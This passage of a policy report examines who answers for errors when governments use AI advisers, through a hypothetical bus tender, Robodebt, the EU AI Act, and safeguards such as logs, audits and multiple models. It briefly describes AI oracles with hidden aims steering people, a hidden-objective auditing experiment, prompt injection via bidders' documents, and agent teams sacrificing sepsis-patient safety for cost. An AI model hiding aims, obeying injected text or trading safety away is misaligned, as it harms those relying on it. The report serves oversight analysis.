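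The ministry can try to recover its costs from the supplier, as Australia recovered part of Deloitte's fee, but the amount depends on the contract. If the buses cost €20 million and the firm would have earned 8 per cent, its lost profit is €1.6 million. If the supplier's contract limits its liability to one year's fee of €200,000, taxpayers bear the other €1.4 million. These figures assume the firm can prove it would have won. If it can show only that it lost a fair chance, a court may award much less.

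### Who could be dismissed?

A minister who wants to end the scandal quickly could dismiss the three officials who signed. They had the formal authority and made the wrong decision, but they had only two days to do 100 hours of reading.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what it did, and this protects the system and the people who chose it. It is unclear whether South Africa's suspended officials are examples, since they had used ChatGPT themselves.

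The opposite worry is that nobody deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to predict or control its behavior, so holding them responsible would be unfair. This is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has contributed to harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. In the bus case, the developer knew nothing about the tender, the ministry's IT staff used the supplier's standard instructions, the commission had no time, and the minister saw a one-page summary.

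One reply is that using AI need not create such gaps. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sinks" for structures that let responsibility drain away, especially responsibility gaps that people hide by treating a machine as a moral agent. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution. The people who gave the commission two days and bought a system that shows a ranking without the reasons for it can answer for those choices, even if they never saw the firm's bid.

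Schmitz and Bryson argue that governments should keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, ensure that the people using a system can verify that it works, and introduce AI only where it does not make the bureaucracy less legitimate or stable. They consider a ministry that fails to do this negligent, and think it should not be able to use the system's opacity as a defence.

Negligence law usually requires only that a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI agents have now publicly exceeded their instructions often enough that their unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. On this view, an official who deploys one without limits on its authority cannot later claim that the harm was unforeseeable. This seems to answer much of Matthias's worry, at least for legal responsibility. A court may soon say more about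 the developers' share of responsibility, because California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for allegedly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

Schmitz and Bryson suggest, less convincingly, that officials can practically always check whether a system is doing its job, even without understanding how it works. In their example, a system highlights disputed points in two documents, and a person can read both to see whether it found the right ones. But checking whether the bus firm deserved fifth place would mean evaluating the six bids again, and competent people might disagree about the answer. So a ministry may be able to design a process that makes someone responsible for each decision, but that person may still be unable to tell whether the AI's advice was right.

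### How Australia traced Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that investigators can trace responsibility through an automated process, but that doing so takes a lot of work. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to identify supposed overpayments of benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the software spread annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months, lost the job and then honestly claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The government then asked the person to disprove a debt that might not exist.

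A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that this use of averages would be unlawful without new legislation, but that the proposal reached the cabinet without that warning. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which Morrison denied. The commission referred individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but some had already left and could not be dismissed. The government paid the refunds and compensation from public money.

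Robodebt supports Schmitz and Bryson's view, because people chose the averaging and left out the legal advice. But it should give the bus firm only limited comfort. The commission reported more than three years after the averaging stopped, and it investigated only after a very large number of people had complained. The calculation was also simple enough that anyone with their payslips could show it was wrong. The firm is alone and has nothing like a payslip to check the ranking against.

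### Does the EU's AI Act cover tenders?

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent commissions from simply signing off on AI advice. Developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under these requirements, it would be hard to defend giving reviewers two days to check 3,000 pages.

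The rule is not yet in force. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

It also probably does not cover the bus tender, because procurement is not one of the eight areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses, although some press reports describe AI systems that evaluate public tenders as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists six of the areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, and law enforcement. datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* lists the other two: migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

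A few tenders might fall under one of these headings. The employment area includes access to self-employment, so it might cover a system that selects individual freelancers. But a system that ranks six companies' offers for buses does not obviously fit under any of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May, so the treatment of borderline cases may still change.

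The European Commission treats a system as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it evaluates whether a person is eligible for a preventive health screening. A system that decides who gets a disabled parking permit might also qualify. A system that influences who wins a €20 million contract apparently does not, which is a little odd because the contract could matter to far more people. The Act focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights, and losing a tender is mostly a commercial harm.

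Suppliers of systems on the list may argue that they are exempt because their software only advises. According to datenrecht.ch, a system poses no significant risk under the Act if it does not influence the substance of a decision. That should exempt a tool that converts bids into a standard format, but not one that produces a ranking a commission signs unchanged.

None of this binds the Albanian government, since Albania is outside the EU. Albania wants to join and would have to adopt EU law first, but even then the AI Act might not cover Diella's planned work on tenders.

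### Records and disclosure

The firm's case depends on what the ministry kept. EU procurement law requires authorities to document how they chose the winner and to keep the file for at least three years. The rule dates from 2014 and does not mention prompts or model versions, so a ministry could keep every human memo and still be unable to reproduce the ranking. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That might be long enough for a bidder who objects at once, but an auditor who notices a pattern two years later could find the logs already deleted.

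Automated systems can keep better records than people do. Sales lists a good audit trail as one advantage of such systems, because developers can program them to record each step, while an official may remember only the conclusion. But Schmitz and Bryson warn that digital systems don't necessarily produce the records needed or prevent people from altering them afterwards. A ministry has to ask for those records, and for protection against changes to them, when it buys the system.

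Even good records may be hard for the firm to get. In English judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions, a public body has a "duty of candour" to explain all the relevant facts to the court. The court does not usually hear witnesses, admit expert evidence or order the body to hand over documents. Sales expects challenges to AI to need more of all three. The firm might have to obtain the system's code, pay an expert to explain it and accept confidentiality rules that protect the supplier's secrets, all within a short time limit. Judges may also have to decide whether a claimant must prove only that the system failed in one case or that the whole system is flawed, which would be much more expensive to prove.

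Local Government Lawyer quotes the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, as saying that judicial review is "not well-suited" to decisions made with automated systems. The Commission also found no specific legal framework for the state's use of these systems.

A right to disclosure helps the firm only if some office exists to enforce it. An independent regulator could inspect a system without waiting for a lawsuit, but few countries have one. Adams and colleagues found independent oversight bodies for AI in only 28 of the 135 countries and jurisdictions they assessed. Where governments had active rules or policies on AI, the researchers found evidence of implementation in just 55 per cent of cases.

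### Should the AI system answer for itself?

The firm could in theory sue the AI system if the law made it a person. The US states of Idaho and Utah ruled this out in 2022 and 2024 with laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

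Schmitz and Bryson reach a similar conclusion because penalties do not reliably control software, which has no career to lose. Developers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but they or an operator can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. Switching a system off may prevent further harm, but they do not consider it a punishment.

Leibo and colleagues think limited personhood could still be useful in some cases. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, a court may find no one to hold responsible. Limited personhood would let the court seize the agent's money or have its software "arrested", as courts do with ships. They also point to New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of Māori effort,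 without anyone having to claim it was conscious. Idaho's law would deny personhood to both the river and the ownerless agent.

This argument is reasonable for agents without owners, but a government adviser isn't one. A ministry bought the bus system, a supplier maintains it, and officials signed its ranking. Making the system a legal person could even harm the firm, because the system could limit liability in the way an underfunded limited company does. If the system held €50,000 and the ministry could direct all claims to it, the firm would recover about 3 per cent of its €1.6 million loss. Leibo and colleagues do not propose this, but a government facing expensive lawsuits might find it attractive.

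Blycha and colleagues would instead register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. This keeps the useful part of personhood, a name that a claimant can look up, without letting the people behind the system avoid responsibility. Albania's decree is a cruder version of this, making the prime minister responsible for Diella. The constitutional argument over whether a minister must be human would matter much less if a named person were responsible for every official AI system.

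### Responsibility without discovery

Someone can usually be held legally responsible for the bus contract, but an error in the ranking may still go unnoticed. The losing firm is poorly placed to detect one. It knows its own bid but not the full contents of the other five, so it cannot tell whether it lost because of a misread price, a general bias towards large manufacturers or a better competitor. It has also seen only one decision, and a bias usually becomes visible only across many.

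Liability law affects only what happens after a wronged bidder notices the mistake. In a hypothetical government that holds 400 tenders a year, an AI system's mistakes change the winner in 20. Perhaps half of the 20 wronged bidders ask for reasons, and two of them discover the mistake from the reasons they are given. If one of those two can afford a lawyer, one of the 20 wrong awards reaches court. These numbers are invented, but a country with excellent liability law could easily do no better.

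Having more people sign off on decisions would not change the calculation much, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice. Giving better reasons to bidders who ask could change it, because they would find more of the mistakes. Most policy advice has no losing bidder to ask for reasons, so an even smaller share of its mistakes probably comes to light.

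## What AI policy advisers have been proposed, and which safeguards would work?

A government could avoid undetected mistakes from AI advisers by not using any, but some researchers think that would be more dangerous than using them.

### The case for AI advisers

The most ambitious case for AI policy advisers is in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. Governments might then face, in quick succession, new weapons, attempts to seize power and disputes over resources in space, and some decisions could not wait for better AI to help with them.

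MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want AI policy advisers, forecasters and tutors for politicians ready beforehand. They complained in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. They also worry that an adviser could flatter a politician and serve her narrow self-interest instead of encouraging her to question her own views. They hope that early work on the rules developers write for their models will set norms for much more capable advisers later.

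In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind the companies it has to supervise. She warns that agencies that put off using AI until a crisis would have to adopt it in a hurry, with less testing, little in-house expertise and perhaps fewer suppliers. This is a good argument even for people who distrust AI, because staff who have practised on low-stakes work are better at spotting its faults. Vaintrob concedes that steady adoption could also make officials too comfortable with AI. Her premise has weakened somewhat since 2025. Brookings found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that adoption had accelerated, though a handful of large agencies account for most of it.

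Governments tend to give more modest reasons. In January 2026 Qatar's cabinet secretariat launched the first phase of a system for preparing, reviewing and analysing laws, according to QNA's *Cabinet Secretariat General Launches Phase 1 of 'Smart Legislative Advisor' Program*. The secretariat developed it with the communications ministry and Scale AI, The Peninsula reported.

| | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Vaintrob | Qatar's programme |
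|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets advice | Political leaders and civil servants, including those who handle secrets | US federal agencies, especially those dealing with security, the economy and AI | The secretariat that prepares draft laws for the cabinet |
| Subjects | AI takeover, destructive technologies, concentration of power | Export controls, cyber defence, treaties, testing of AI | Proposed and existing laws |
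| Power | Advice only | Anything from staff assistants to automated processes | Analysis before a draft reaches the cabinet; no announced power to block one |
| Harm expected without it | Leaders caught unprepared | A government too weak to oversee AI companies, or rushed adoption in a crisis | Slow reviews of large volumes of documents |

Qatar's expected benefit is the easiest to check, because the secretariat can time its reviews. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear a far worse harm, but it depends on a forecast about AI that may be wrong.

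Other proposals would bring AI closer to the decision. *Governing in the Age of AI*, a joint report by the Tony Blair Institute and the company Faculty, would give every minister the help of a "National Policy Twin". CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* suggests that AI could generate a menu of policy options for the White House. That would help on busy days, but it would also give the system the influence over shortlists described earlier.

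In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines every government listening to trustworthy AI advisers and so finding agreements that restrain dangerous AI development. His argument depends on the advisers being trustworthy, and he lists several reasons why they might not be. The proposals cover the value of an excellent adviser in much more detail than how a minister could tell that she has one.

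### Tools and oracles

People have long argued about whether an AI system that only gives answers is safer than one that acts. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent pursuing goals, and suggested building "tool AI" instead. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route, shows it with some alternatives and leaves the driving to the user.

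In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a system that only answers questions an "oracle" and thought it would be easier to contain than one that acts. But an oracle with hidden aims could choose answers that lead people to serve those aims. Even a tool without aims might search so many plans that it finds one that meets the stated goal in a way nobody wanted.

Limiting an AI system to an advisory role removes some dangers. A system that cannot transfer money will not transfer it by mistake, and any harmful step must be taken by a person, who might refuse. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person can judge the advice. Judging it is easier when results appear quickly, as with driving directions, than in areas such as pensions, where bad advice may go unnoticed until after the minister who followed it has retired.

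Rules for military AI show how an advisory label can help a system escape scrutiny. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a "flawed presumption" about the human role. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes a related worry of OpenAI's Sam Altman, that models could "accidentally take over the world" if leaders became unable to make decisions without them.

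Bostrom suggested asking an untrusted oracle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One example is "Which existing laws conflict with this bill?", because a lawyer can read the laws the system names, although she could still miss a conflict it left out. The answer to "Which bill should we pass?" is not easy to check, so a government needs other safeguards for questions like that. Nobody appears to have tested the safeguards below on real advice to ministers, so the evidence comes from related cases.

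### Independent human analysis

Officials who work out their own answer before reading the AI's have a chance of noticing a missing option or a slanted choice of evidence. They also stay informed, which helps them keep real authority over the decision.

British cabinet procedure offers a small example of independent analysis without AI. When ministers planned to extend a charge on plastic bags in 2018–19, the proposal at first left out small retailers. Nesta, a British innovation charity, credits the correction to the "write-round", in which a department circulates its plan to the rest of the cabinet. But some physicians and cadets adopted the AI's wrong answers even after deciding for themselves, so independent analysis needs people who are prepared to defend it.

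A government could also run out of officials who can judge AI drafts. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* points out that junior officials learn a subject by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, which are tasks that language models do quickly. A ministry that gives these tasks to AI might save time for ten years before it notices the shortage. The institute suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff while testing other ways to train them, such as apprenticeships or time spent working in the services they will later make policy for. Reserving tasks reduces the time AI saves, but it seems worthwhile.

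The safeguard also fails if the analysts quietly ask the same model. Having them write a draft before the AI comments can help, because they have to think about the problem first. In May 2026 a British minister told parliament that officials who draft laws most commonly use AI to check and criticise their drafts, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026).

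### Several models from different suppliers

Bostrom also suggested asking several slightly different oracles the same question and showing people an answer only if all of them gave it. A ministry could learn at least as much from disagreement. If models from three suppliers recommend Bid A and the cabinet's AI adviser recommends Bid B, the ministry should find out why. The comparison could expose a secret loyalty, an altered instruction or a bad update at one company.

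Comparing answers from several models cannexpose a fault that all of them share, such as the tendency to overrate AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found. An official who saw three models agree on an inflated estimate would probably become more confident in it. A hidden instruction in a bidder's documents might also reach every model.

Having AI systems criticise each other's work may not help much either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose whether to put safety or cost first.

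Teams of one manager and eight programmers gave up more safety than a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 it was about 35 points lower, and with two less capable models it was at most about 5 points lower. The researchers tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

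Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work and were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, discover that it harmed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task, but for less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender.

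The experiment shows that adding reviewers is not enough if each of them can leave the overall result to someone else. Each team used only one model, so the experiment does not show that critics from different suppliers would fail.

### Published instructions and logs

Publishing an adviser's standing instructions would make it riskier to alter them secretly, as someone did with Grok. It would also reveal value choices that the public should debate. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls for policy evaluation to be transparent about such choices and to use criteria that others can reuse. If an adviser is instructed to value domestic jobs above low prices, a member of parliament can object without knowing anything about AI.

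Instructions don't show whether the model's weights are biased, however, or which documents the system received. For that, the ministry needs logs of every question, file, answer and model version. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", so the supplier keeps no record of the exchanges. Such terms protect secrets, but they mean that only the ministry could keep a log.

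If a ministry published an AI adviser's instructions for a tender before the deadline, bidders could tailor their bids to them, so the ministry could publish them afterwards. Officials who expect their questions to become public may ask the awkward ones from a private account, so giving the full logs to an auditor would be better than publishing them.

### Outside audits

Outside auditors can look for patterns across hundreds of logged recommendations, but they probably need more than logs to find a hidden aim. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim. A government that wants a useful audit has to secure that access for the auditor before it signs the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

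Few bodies outside the executive could do this work today. Forethought says that legislatures often lack both access and capacity. Vaintrob recommends building up testing staff and computing power inside government, in partnership with companies and outside evaluators. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests a cheaper option, which is for courts and Congress to use AI systems to help them examine an agency's decision. This could give a small parliamentary committee expertise it could not afford to hire. But if the committee and the agency use the same model, it may just repeat the agency's reasoning to the committee.

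Records of real advice are also harder for a model to game than tests before an appointment, though they take time to accumulate.

### Comparing advice with outcomes

A ministry could record its AI adviser's predictions and later check whether they came true. This works well for catching errors in forecasts the adviser makes often, such as how many permit applications a new system will handle without staff.

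Checking an adviser's forecasts against outcomes is slow for larger decisions. Suppose that honest cost forecasts tend to miss by about 30 per cent in either direction, and that a slanted adviser's forecasts also run 10 per cent too high on average. Officials would need about 36 finished projects before they could begin to distinguish the slant from chance. At six projects a year that takes six years, and the ministry will have replaced the model several times by then. Officials also cannot learn from outcomes what would have happened under the option that ministers rejected.

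Testing an adviser on past decisions is faster. *GPS-Bench* (2026) describes a simulator that estimates, among other things, whether a proposed AI rule would become law. It estimates an 11 per cent chance for a compulsory levy to fund worker retraining. The simulator reproduced recent history closely enough to be useful for exploring scenarios, but the paper says it is not meant for prediction. It is also much easier to establish whether a rule passed than whether it was a good idea. A test on ordinary decisions would miss an adviser that fails only on the largest ones.

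### Limits on subject matter

A government could bar its adviser from subjects on which it has a conflict of interest, most obviously rules about AI itself.

A softer limit would allow AI to describe a political choice but not make it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* sees value in systems that set out trade-offs and identify who would win and lose under each option, so that democratic institutions can choose. It also warns that how these systems frame the options could manipulate the debate instead of informing it. A ban on recommendations would not prevent this, because a table of winners and losers can favour one option as effectively as a recommendation.

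There seems to be no direct evidence on how well such limits work, and they have two obvious weaknesses. First, many subjects overlap, so an adviser barred from AI policy could still influence it through energy policy, for example through a rule on electricity prices that affects data centres. Second, officials may evade the limit, much as some British council staff reportedly used ChatGPT in secret. A ban on AI advice about AI might therefore move that advice from a logged system to officials' phones.

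### A named official who signs

Srinivasan and colleagues found that making one agent responsible for the whole result helped more than the reviews did, though the benefit varied across models. The manager appointed one of the eight programmers as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In the sepsis task, it brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. In a separate test in which agents wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

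The lead in these experiments was an AI agent, and all the models came from Anthropic. The target was to match the behaviour of one agent working alone, so a lead would not correct a fault that the single agent already had. Applying the result to civil servants requires a small extrapolation, but the explanation fits them too. The lead knew the goal for the whole system and had the authority to act on it, while a reviewer could send back one part of the work and still leave others responsible for the result.

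Australia has adopted part of this idea. According to its Department of Finance, the government says that human decision-makers remain accountable for decisions, and agencies have named officials accountable for AI. Each agency was also due to have a Chief AI Officer by July 2026 to drive adoption. Keeping the two posts separate is sensible, because someone whose success depends on adoption has a reason to overlook faults. A central committee reviews high-risk uses, but its advice is not binding, so an agency under pressure could go ahead anyway.

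A signature alone does very little, as the bus commission showed. Naming an official mostly determines who gets blamed, unless that official has enough time, the independent analysis and the power to hold a paper back from the cabinet.

### A ministry that regulates AI companies

Suppose a ministry wants to require outside safety tests before companies release their most capable models, and its AI adviser runs on a model from one of those companies. Refusing all AI help would put the ministry at a disadvantage, because the companies will use AI to prepare their case, and Vaintrob expects AI-assisted lobbying to increase their influence. But biased advice could do the most lasting damage on this subject, and Goldhaber notes that developers would have a strong incentive to push subtly against concerns about catastrophic risk.

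The ministry could divide the work according to how easily people can check it.

| Task | Role of AI | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the options | Adds to a list that staff have already written | Staff and outside experts look for gaps |
| Finding other countries' rules | Does most of the search | Staff read the laws it cites |
| Estimating the cost of tests | Gives a figure with every assumption stated | Staff replace the assumptions and compare with real test budgets |
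| Choosing a rule | Raises objections to the staff's choice | The responsible official answers them in writing |
| Drafting the law | Looks for loopholes and contradictions | A human drafter decides what to change |

The ministry could test the cost estimate using Trabelsi and colleagues' method of changing only the AI label. It could ask the adviser what an inspection rule would cost a chemical company, then ask again about an AI company with identical staff, revenue and paperwork. If the adviser answers €4 million for the chemical company and €5 million for the AI company, officials have a reason to distrust it on this subject.

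Comparing the adviser with models from other suppliers would help less than usual here. It might reveal that the adviser favours its own maker, but every supplier is an AI company and may gain from a weaker rule. The ministry could run an openly available model on its own computers, which would prevent the developer from changing it later, but any bias from its training would remain.

Human contacts matter more than usual in AI policy. The Institute for Government argued in early 2025 that an official with friends inside AI companies would often understand better than a language model where policy needed to go, because much of the newest knowledge was not yet written down. Search tools have since narrowed this gap, but they cannot find what companies have not published. The official would also need contacts among the companies' critics, because her friends inside the companies, like the model,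 might be biased.

The people who buy AI for a ministry should not also write the rules for its use. Vaintrob recommends exploring ways to separate the incentives of the two groups. Britain has moved them closer together. In July 2026 it created a taskforce to lead AI adoption across the public sector and placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The same office took over responsibility for the AI Security Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Being nearer to the prime minister may help the institute's testers get their warnings heard, but it also means that an office promoting AI oversees the body that looks for AI's dangers. No evidence suggests that this has influenced a test, but a ministry designing its own arrangement could avoid the question by keeping the two functions in separate offices.

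The official who signs should therefore come from the side that writes the rule, and her performance should not be judged by how much AI the ministry uses. If she instructed the adviser to favour strict regulation to offset the companies' influence, its conclusion would be set in advance, and Goldhaber warns that nobody can trust such an adviser. The companies would be right to dismiss its advice, and the ministry would lose its chance to find out if the rule was bad.
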